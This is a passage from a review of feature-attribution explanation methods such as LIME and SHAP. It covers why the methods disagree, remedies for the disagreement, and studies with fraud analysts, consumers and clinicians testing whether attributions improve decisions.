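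Only one of the 15 pairs compares LIME with Kernel SHAP, the comparison that matters most to the readers this report describes. Six pairs compare two gradient-based methods, and these show why methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes at the case itself, consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both consistently disagreed with Gradient × Input.

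Two explanations can rank features differently even when the model is linear. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.002 for each thousand of salary and subtracts 0.05 for each missed payment, and an applicant earns 50 thousand and has missed one payment. The gradients, which measure the effect of one more unit of each feature, are 0.002 and −0.05, so missed payments rank first. Multiplying the gradients by the applicant's values gives the amount each feature contributes to the score, +0.10 and −0.05, so salary ranks first.

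LIME and Kernel SHAP can agree closely. On photographs, where both treated whole segments of the picture as features, their rank correlation was 0.90 and their signed rank agreement was 0.82. This is probably because both methods then work in much the same way, by removing segments and measuring how the prediction changes.

A more recent comparison on loans found less agreement. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models to predict defaults from 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but two random lists would share about six, since the model had only 17 inputs. The order matched much less well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43 (also on a scale from −1 to 1), and a value that high could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.18). Someone reading this model's charts could have some confidence in the list of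 leading features but little in their order.

### Which explanation people choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study to see how people choose between conflicting explanations. The 25 participants were 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers from industry. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of charts for the COMPAS neural network, with all seven features shown, and rated how far each pair agreed. Anyone who saw some disagreement then chose which chart to rely on, or answered "it depends", and explained why.

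Participants said that the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. According to the paper's main text, the researchers chose examples to show various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods agreed best. If the appendix is right, the charts would disagree more in typical cases.

When Kernel SHAP was one of two conflicting explanations, participants relied on it 66.7% of the time. They relied on Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of all disagreements they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

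| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a more recent paper | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% |

The first and third reasons don't depend on the defendant or the prediction. A participant who picks Kernel SHAP because its theory is more rigorous would pick it in every other case too, whatever the charts showed. Consistency is an advantage, but the theory doesn't guarantee that SHAP values measure what the participant wanted to know.

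Choosing between explanations by intuition is more dangerous in model review. With the pneumonia model, a doctor who trusted the more plausible of two charts would have discarded the one that showed the asthma fault. One participant noticed that a chart gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might reflect biased data. Such a chart is a reason to investigate the model further, even if another method's chart looks more sensible.

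The best answer came from a participant who said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline or understand how the model behaves near that case. Others said they would ask an expert in the field or want to see the feature values first.

The researchers told all participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk, so the study can't show whether people choose differently when they suspect an error. The task was also slightly unrealistic because one of the seven inputs was whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, which a judge couldn't know when using the score.

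The paper's headline finding is that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them, but this percentage is based on 14 of the 25 participants. Of the 20 who had used explanation methods, one declined to answer questions about daily work and five said they did not see disagreements, including three who had not really paid attention. Of the remaining 14, seven had a personal rule, such as favouring a well-documented package; five had no way to resolve disagreements; and two used or suggested a measure of how faithful an explanation is to the model. The 12 people in the first two groups make up the 86%, and they are just under half of all 25 participants.

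### Conflicting reasons for an intensive-care alert

Intensive-care staff seem much less troubled by such conflicts. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. Eleven had used computer-based decision support, none of which used AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

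The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger a hospital's early-warning system. For each of two patients, the screen listed the top three factors according to two explanation methods, which the paper calls Method 1 and Method 2. For the first patient, Method 1 ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while Method 2's list omitted it. For the second patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

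Rahman and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies weren't a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh it alongside everything else they know.

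If one method attributes a patient alert to respiratory rate and the other to blood pressure, a nurse can check both in a minute or two, and she would have gone to the bedside after seeing either explanation. A policy researcher who gets two different lists of reasons for a loan model's refusals has no comparable check, and the lists may lead to opposite conclusions about the model.

But the participants still paid attention to the explanations. Twelve said they trust a tool more when it fits their own reasoning, and a senior doctor preferred one method's list because it fitted the doctor's existing knowledge. Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people. One of the three participants who said conflicting explanations can lead to the same decision also complained that information out of context was enough to "make me less certain".

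In both scenarios, the patient really did deteriorate. The study therefore supports tolerating conflicting explanations when an alert is correct, but bedside staff don't know in advance which alerts are correct. Suppose the model raises a false alarm for a stable patient. One method attributes the alert to a fast heart rate, caused by recent physiotherapy, and the other to a low oxygen reading, caused by a slipped sensor. A nurse who sees only the first chart might dismiss the alert, while one who sees only the second might start oxygen treatment. Rahman and colleagues did not test such cases and call for research on predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

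The study was also small and used a desktop prototype, so nobody had to act on an alert while caring for other patients. Rahman and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Is one of the charts wrong?

Two charts can differ because of a mistake or because they measure different things. Müller and colleagues separate three comparisons that readers easily mix up: the same method run twice on one model, one method applied to two models, and two methods applied to one model. Krishna and colleagues studied only the last kind. An analyst who changes one thing at a time can usually find the source of a conflict.

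| Difference between the charts | Is a chart wrong? | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| One explains approval, the other refusal | No, but the signs need reversing before a comparison | Check which outcome each chart explains |
| Too few random samples | Probably | Rerun with more samples |
| LIME's linear model fits poorly | The LIME chart is a poor guide to the model | Check the measure of fit |
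| Different background data | No | Choose the group to compare the person with |
| Different rules for filling in unknown features | No | Decide whether the question is about the model's formula or about patterns in the data |
| Different ways of sharing joint effects | No | Change the features separately and together, and rerun the model |
| Different models | No | Explain the model that makes the decision |

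Readers can check for errors by comparing Tree SHAP with Kernel SHAP. If both use the same background data, the same rule for unknown features and the same units, they estimate the same numbers, so any difference larger than the sampling noise indicates an error. A difference between LIME and SHAP doesn't by itself indicate an error, because the two would usually differ even with unlimited samples.

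Random variation is still the first thing to check, since LIME can rank features differently when it is rerun. In Patel's experiments, LIME's contribution for age varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. When Patel replaced exact ages with broad ranges, SHAP responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME, although part of that gap may come from what the two methods measure. Two charts that agreed may therefore disagree after an analyst simplifies the data, even if neither method has malfunctioned.

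Joint effects are a less obvious cause. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give an example in which a model's formula includes the term 3*X*₁*X*₂. *X*₁ averages zero, and *X*₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. For a case with *X*₁ = 1 and *X*₂ = 1, the term adds 3 to the prediction. Three reasonable methods give *X*₁ three different contributions:

- A method that looks at *X*₁ alone gives 0, because without *X*₂ the effect could equally be +3 or −3.
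- A method that removes *X*₁ from the full record gives 3, because the whole term disappears.
- SHAP gives 1.5, because it splits the joint effect equally between the two features.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know how the prediction would change if a test result were unavailable needs the second figure, while someone who wants to divide the whole prediction among its inputs needs the third.

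Correlated features cause similar conflicts, even between two sets of SHAP values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that one version of Tree SHAP ignores correlations between features and another accounts for them, and that analysts usually leave the choice to the software's default. Two hospitals could both report "SHAP values" for the same patient and model, but with different signs for the same feature.

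Explanations can also disagree because they describe different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with the same predictive behaviour on 24 datasets. Attributions were usually similar for models of the same type, but agreed much less across types, such as between tree-based and linear models. A bank might replace its tree-based model with a logistic regression that approves the same people and find that the usual reasons for refusal have changed. The old reasons weren't necessarily wrong, since they described the old model.

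Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This holds in general, but a reader with a specific purpose can often choose between them. If an applicant wants to know whether a raise would have changed the decision, the model can be rerun with the higher salary, and a chart that contradicts the result is wrong for that purpose.

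### Proposed remedies

Some researchers try to combine the explanations. Pratama and Tseng rescale the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range and average them, hoping that agreement between the methods will cancel out what is peculiar to each. They then question whether the two agree well enough for the average to be meaningful. In the worked case, if salary had +0.09 under LIME and −0.09 under SHAP, a simple average would be zero, and salary would disappear from the chart even though both methods put it in the top three.

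Their system passed the four leading averaged features to a small language model to write the reasons in prose. In one case they checked, the language model wrongly described three factors as raising the risk of default when the attributions showed them lowering it. A reader who saw only the prose would see no sign of this error or of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines explanations from several models. It leaves out LIME and SHAP because their robustness scores on bank-marketing and home-equity credit data fell below the study's threshold of 0.50. Averaging explanations can reduce random errors, but when two explanations address different questions, their average doesn't answer either one.

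Another approach is to train the model so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. In outline, training minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(E_1,E_2)$$

where *L*_task measures prediction errors, *D* measures how far two explanations differ in their scores and ranks, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers trained neural networks to make the plain gradient agree with Integrated Gradients. On Californian housing data, those two methods' pairwise rank agreement on new cases rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the training had not used, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

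Training for agreement reduced accuracy somewhat, by less than two percentage points in one example, but the networks still beat a linear model on all three datasets. The training probably makes the model behave more like a linear one near each case, so the methods disagree less. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. Agreement is also weaker evidence once a developer has trained for it, just as a test score means less if the pupil saw the questions beforehand.

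Herbinger and colleagues keep the model unchanged and divide the cases into groups within which the methods agree. In their example, if the analyst explains only the cases with *X*₂ = 1, the joint term becomes 3*X*₁, and all three methods give *X*₁ a contribution of 3. If salary affects a loan model's predictions differently for homeowners and renters, a policy researcher could likewise explain the model separately for each group.

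However, grouping changes whom each applicant is compared with. Among homeowners, owning a home contributes nothing because everyone in the background data owns one. If an analyst divided applicants by gender to make the methods agree, gender would contribute zero in both groups, even if the model penalised women. A reviewer looking for discrimination would still need a comparison across the whole population.

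Two participants in Krishna and colleagues' study suggested measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model. But there are many such measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that users are left unsure which to choose. Suppose a model adds 0.10 for any salary above 40 thousand and otherwise ignores salary. For an applicant who earns 50 thousand, changing the salary by one or two thousand has no effect, so the chart that ranks salary last scores better on a test based on small changes. Replacing the salary with 30 thousand lowers the prediction by 0.10, so the chart that ranks salary first may score better on a test based on replacement. Both tests are faithful to the model, so the reader still has to choose which question to ask.

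*XALIGN* (2026) displays Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME together and shows for which values of a feature they conflict. On German Credit data, the methods showed similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status, but did not always agree on direction or size elsewhere. Conflicts can point to places where the model is strongly nonlinear, features interact or there are few similar cases, and a reviewer may want to examine these. Agreement makes it less likely that a pattern is an artifact of one method, but all three can agree on a relationship that the model has learned wrongly.

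Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. Even a short version would help in the worked case, where labelling the charts "LIME: effect of a higher salary" and "SHAP: compared with approved applicants" would stop the opposite signs from looking like a contradiction.

The lender should choose the comparison before it sees the charts, just as it should choose the groups of features. Otherwise it can send whichever list of reasons is easier to defend.

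## Do people decide better when they see attributions?

Most of the heart-failure professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed preferred SHAP charts to the alternatives, but a preference doesn't show that the charts improve decisions. An explanation can affect four separate outcomes:

- how much people like it
- how often they accept the model's advice
- how often they decide correctly
- whether they notice that the model is faulty

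One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a model advises doctors whether to admit or discharge each of 100 patients, and its advice is right for 80. A doctor who rejects the advice does the opposite, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision.

| Invented example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
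| All advice accepted (of 100) | 76 | 86 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 74 |

The explanation makes the doctors accept more advice, but most of the extra advice they accept is wrong. If the model is right with probability *a*, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}=a\,\Delta p-(1-a)\,\Delta q$$

where Δ*p* is the change in the share of right advice that people accept and Δ*q* is the change for wrong advice. Here that is 0.8 × 0.025 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.06. If both shares had risen equally, accuracy would have improved, because this model is right more than half the time. A study that reports only total acceptance therefore can't show whether an explanation helped.

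Noticing that a model is faulty is also different from catching its individual mistakes. If all 20 mistakes concerned patients with asthma, a doctor could overrule every one without seeing the pattern, which a policy researcher reviewing the model needs to see.

### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

Two finance experiments measured decisions directly, both with the same three professional fraud analysts. The experiments are evidence about fraud review, not about loan officers or policy researchers. The analysts checked orders for an online retailer that uses a random forest to give each order a fraud score. The retailer automatically approves low-scoring orders and refuses high-scoring ones, so the analysts mostly see orders with intermediate scores, where the model's prediction is uncertain.

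*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a simpler attribution method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features, out of 111, with the largest contributions to the fraud score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The analysts reviewed 200 orders with the order details only, then 200 with the score added, then 300 with each type of explanation. The researchers balanced the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent.

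| 2021: what the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders refused | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and Tree SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

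The score alone made the analysts about 15 seconds faster but barely more accurate than chance. With explanations, their accuracy rose to 57–60%, still below the 62% they achieved without the model. This improvement wasn't statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain, with SHAP, was less than nine points.

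In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the fraud rate at 15%, the actual rate among reviewed orders, and let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In each of seven arms, the analysts reviewed 500 orders they had not seen before.

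Two of the arms used placebo explanations. One listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. If real explanations had helped only because they made the analysts stop and think, the placebos should have helped too.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose, it is

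$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{refused}}+3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{good}}}$$

Here *V* is the dollar value of the good orders that analysts refused, the frauds they missed, and all good orders. A good order counts for four times its value because the customer will probably come back. Refusing one costs 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay with another card and will usually return. A missed fraud costs three times its value, partly because it can attract more fraud.

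Suppose 100 orders are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who approves them all is right 85% of the time, with a regret of 13.2%. An analyst who refuses nine of the frauds and 12 of the good orders is right less often, 82% of the time, but has a lower regret of 8.1%.

| 2022: what the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Regret | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
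| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Details, score and Tree SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. No explanation significantly improved accuracy or regret over the score alone, and Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, because they refused fewer good customers but missed more fraud.

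The times include ten minutes that the researchers added for each order an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The score reduced the share of such orders from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. With Tree SHAP the share rose to 3.2%, which accounts for about six of the 16 extra seconds. Analysts probably spent the other ten or so seconds reading and checking the explanation.

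The analysts' own impressions were much more favourable. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the quality of the information lower when the features were random or irrelevant, so they could tell these explanations from sensible ones, but this didn't change how well they decided.

The analysts' opinions were not consistent either. In 2021 they rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly. The same feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, and Jesus and colleagues thought this lack of variety was probably the reason for the low rating. But in 2022 the analysts gave LIME the highest ratings for confidence and quality of information.

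### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Jesus and colleagues (2021) concluded that adding explanations to the score improved on the score alone, but Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that it did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jesus and colleagues report that their gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. The studies differ more clearly on the effect of the score alone. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 but raised it by almost six in 2022, so explanations in the later study had no lost accuracy to recover.

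The share of fraudulent orders is probably an important reason for the difference. In both experiments the analysts approved most orders, which is sensible when 15% are fraudulent but leads to many mistakes when half are. If only 15% of orders had been fraudulent in 2021, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of good orders, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score, 79% with SHAP and 81% with LIME. Accuracy would then have been higher with SHAP or LIME than with the details alone. But analysts who expected less fraud might have behaved differently.

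Explanations didn't improve accuracy in 2022 either, so the switch from accuracy to regret matters less for this comparison than for judging the score. The score improved accuracy significantly but reduced regret by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra correct decisions came from analysts no longer refusing good orders, a mistake that adds little regret.

The larger samples and the option to pass on an order may also have affected the results. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these things at once, their experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

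Each arm had 500 orders, but at a fraud rate of 15%, only about 75 of them were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score and 38% with SHAP. With so few frauds, that difference could be due to chance, but the explanations may also have made the analysts miss more fraud.

The order of the arms is another problem. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they got faster because they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense. Another carefully read and checked each one, but expected to speed up as their trust grew. Unlike at work, the analysts got no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so it doesn't show what they might have learned to do with explanations over several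 months.

### Simulating the analysts

Professional analysts are expensive to recruit, so Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried replacing them with machine-learning models. They trained each simulated analyst on 1,000 orders and tested it on 500 others. It had to predict fraud from the order details, the score and one type of explanation, all of which the real analysts had seen. If an explanation contained useful information that the human analysts had overlooked, the simulated analyst might find it.

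Regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without an explanation. The margins of error overlapped, so as in the human experiment, no explanation method was clearly better than showing no explanation. This is weak confirmation, since two imprecise studies can easily both fail to find a difference. The simulated analysts also predicted the real analysts' decisions on individual orders no better than the fraud score did.

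The result still makes sense. The software calculates an attribution from the order and the model, so the attribution adds no new facts about the customer. It can help an analyst find the important details sooner or see why the score is high, but it can't show that the customer's card was stolen last week.

Martin and colleagues then removed the order details and kept only the score and the six-feature explanation. The simulated analysts did almost as well with TreeInterpreter and only slightly worse with SHAP, but significantly worse with LIME. Analysts might therefore be able to save time by reading only the explanation.

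To see whether that would suit the real analysts, the researchers asked them to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each feature was for each possible reason to approve or refuse an order. The features in the explanations averaged 2.05–2.21 for fraudulent orders but only 1.22–1.28 for legitimate ones. The analysts explained that when an order is legitimate, all its features can be similarly important. A list of six features therefore suits refusals much better than approvals, since a mismatched address may be enough to refuse an order, but an analyst approving one wants to see that nothing is wrong anywhere.

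### Can consumers spot a bad credit decision?

A much larger experiment tested the fourth outcome, whether people notice a faulty model, but its participants were members of the public. For *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Each participant judged five invented credit applications and earned money for right answers. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes.

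Two of the five decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals:

- In one, the algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant didn't have.
- In another, it relied entirely on a debt-collection record and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- In the third, it failed to consider important information, including an income of £280,000.

Participants could find the first error by comparing the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile. To find the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense, as a policy researcher does in a model review.

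The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the available data, with the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the features the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. The third added averages and data sources to the second, and the fourth also gave the algorithm's exact rule. All four were tables based on a simple decision tree, not SHAP charts, but the second gives similar information to a feature attribution.

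| Result | All data | Features used | Features with averages and sources | Same, with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly overall | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted the ignored information | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
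| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning were more confident but worse at noticing when it was bad, even though they understood the explanation. About 85% of those who saw the features used could identify the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. The group that saw all the data accepted the correct refusal about as often as the others did, so it didn't notice more bad reasoning just by challenging more refusals.

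Belton and colleagues suggest that an explanation of the algorithm's reasoning leads people to check whether the algorithm followed its own rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. They present this as a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't test how participants reasoned. The share of participants who spotted the reliance on one feature fell from 71% to 59% when the exact rule was added, which fits the hypothesis.

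With SHAP's usual settings, a feature the model never uses won't appear near the top of the chart, so anyone who reads only the top features won't see it. To find out what information a credit model doesn't use, a reviewer has to start with a list of what it should use and check which items are missing.

Experts might do better than these participants, who had no training in credit and judged only five cases. The right answers also depended partly on the researchers' definition, which counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Real lenders consider other things as well. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

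### Blood orders before surgery

In medicine, experiments more often measure whether doctors accept advice than whether they decide correctly. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. A system predicted how much blood a patient would need for chest surgery. Each clinician decided on an invented case, saw the system's advice and then decided again.

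The clinicians saw the advice in three forms, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the three forms so that practice wouldn't favour one of them. They measured acceptance by how far a clinician moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{first decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{first decision}}$$

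A doctor who first orders two units of blood, sees a prediction of four and changes the order to three has a weight of 0.5. Zero means ignoring the prediction, and one means adopting it completely.

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice: senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice: fellows (specialist trainees) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
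| Weight of advice: residents (junior trainees) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all clinicians (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Among senior doctors, adding SHAP increased the weight of advice by about 0.7 standard deviations, and adding the clinical explanation increased it by another 0.5. Among residents, the increases were about 0.2 and 0.5. These effects are substantial, but the groups were small and the differences among the fellows could be due to chance. SHAP added about half a standard deviation to usability, and the clinical explanation added about a third of one.

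Trust and acceptance didn't always rise together. Clinicians in surgical departments trusted the system significantly more with each addition, but their weight of advice hardly changed. It was 0.48 with the result alone, 0.50 with SHAP and 0.58 with the clinical explanation. Surgeons may have firmer views about how much blood their own patients need. A survey of their trust would have been a poor guide to how they used the advice.

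The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the final orders were right. If the patient needed two units, the doctor who moved from two to three made a worse decision, and one who moved to four would have scored higher for acceptance. Greater acceptance improves decisions only if the system predicts better than the clinicians, or if the clinicians can tell when it doesn't.

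The design also can't show whether the SHAP chart is necessary. The clinical explanation always came with a chart, so the same text without one might have worked just as well.

### Small studies that mostly measure opinions

The blood experiment had 63 participants, which is large for its field. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in systems that support clinical decisions, and found that they typically included fewer than 25 clinicians. If 20 clinicians each make one decision, the difference between 60% and 75% correct is three people. Having each clinician judge many cases helps, but it doesn't make 20 people representative of all doctors.

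The review's main table lists clinicians' perceptions of each system as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. This suggests that clinicians rarely object to explanations, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. Algeffari and colleagues likewise say that their own favourable ratings from five clinicians should not be taken as evidence of clinical benefit.

A few of the reviewed studies examined whether people's judgments improved, with mixed results. In one, physicians assessed surgical risk better after using a system that showed the three features contributing most to each prediction. But the review's description suggests that they received the risk estimate and the features together, so the estimate alone might have produced the improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study of SHAP for the same reason. Its five anaesthetists predicted dangerously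 low oxygen levels better with the system than without it, but none of them used the system's predictions without SHAP.

Another study found that LIME explanations made clinicians more confident about predictions of a dangerous heart rhythm but didn't change their decisions. In a neurology study that compared several types of explanation, clinicians who found the explanations easier to understand tended to perform worse. The explanations may not have caused the poorer performance, but the correlation is another reason not to use clinicians' ratings of explanations as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

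Some of the clearer gains in diagnostic accuracy come from studies using X-rays. In one study in the review, 16 specialists diagnosed spinal fractures more accurately with a system that marked the relevant parts of the image. These results may not apply to attributions for tables of data, because a radiologist can look at the marked area and see whether the bone is broken, but a doctor can't check a diagnosis in the same way by looking at a bar beside "creatinine".

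Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations. They write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

To settle whether people decide better when they see attributions, a study would need a group that sees the prediction without an explanation, and some of the advice would have to be wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues meet the second requirement in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, where they gave 19 intensive-care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations. They chose this design because explanations have been proposed as a way to help doctors reject unsafe advice. Eye tracking shows whether physicians looked at an explanation, but not whether they used it to reject a dangerous dose.

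### Does text written from SHAP values help or persuade?

A language model can turn a prediction, its leading features and their contributions into a short report that a doctor can read without knowing what a SHAP value is. Ordinary language can make attributions easier to use, as it did for the healthcare workers who tried TalkToModel.

Reports written from SHAP values are hard to evaluate because readers like text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, using members of the public to represent patients and medical students to represent healthcare workers. People seemed to understand and trust Occlusion-1 more, but when the researchers took format into account, only its text version did better than the SHAP chart. This suggests that people mainly preferred text to charts. Readers might therefore trust a written report more than a SHAP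 chart even if both contained the same information.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked 12 cardiologists to rate reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. The reports explained how a program had classified single heartbeats from wearable monitors.

| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed (of 12) |
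|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| The report increases trust | 11 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 |

The survey can't support Khalid and colleagues' conclusion that the reports solve the problem of the model being a black box. The cardiologists made no diagnoses, and no comparison group saw only the prediction or only the chart. Eleven of the 12 participants reported more trust, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as an early round of expert feedback, not a clinical validation.

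In one of the reports, the language model included a claim that came from its general knowledge of medicine, not from the SHAP values. The program had classified a beat as abnormal with 92% confidence, and the largest contributions included a very wide QRS complex, the part of the heart tracing produced when the main chambers contract. The language model reported this correctly, then added that the wide QRS complex was a strong sign of a premature ventricular contraction, a type of extra beat. The claim is good cardiology, but a cardiologist who finds the report convincing may be agreeing with a textbook fact instead of checking how the program works.

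The same process could make a wrong prediction convincing. The program's most common serious error, at 6.4%, was confusing premature beats that start in the heart's upper chambers with those that start in the lower chambers. After such an error, the language model would receive the wrong classification and the contributions behind it, and could write an equally fluent report supporting that classification. The cardiologists rated reports on representative normal and abnormal beats, so the survey provides little evidence of how they would react to such a mistake.

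To test whether the text helps, researchers could give three groups of cardiologists a mixture of right and wrong classifications, either with the prediction alone, with a SHAP chart or with a written report. A fourth group could get a well-written report about randomly chosen features, like the placebos given to the fraud analysts. The real reports would be helping if they led cardiologists to accept more right classifications and fewer wrong ones. If acceptance of both rose by the same amount, the reports would only be making cardiologists follow the program more often. Accuracy could still improve if the program were usually right, but a hospital could get the same benefit by telling staff to rely on it more.
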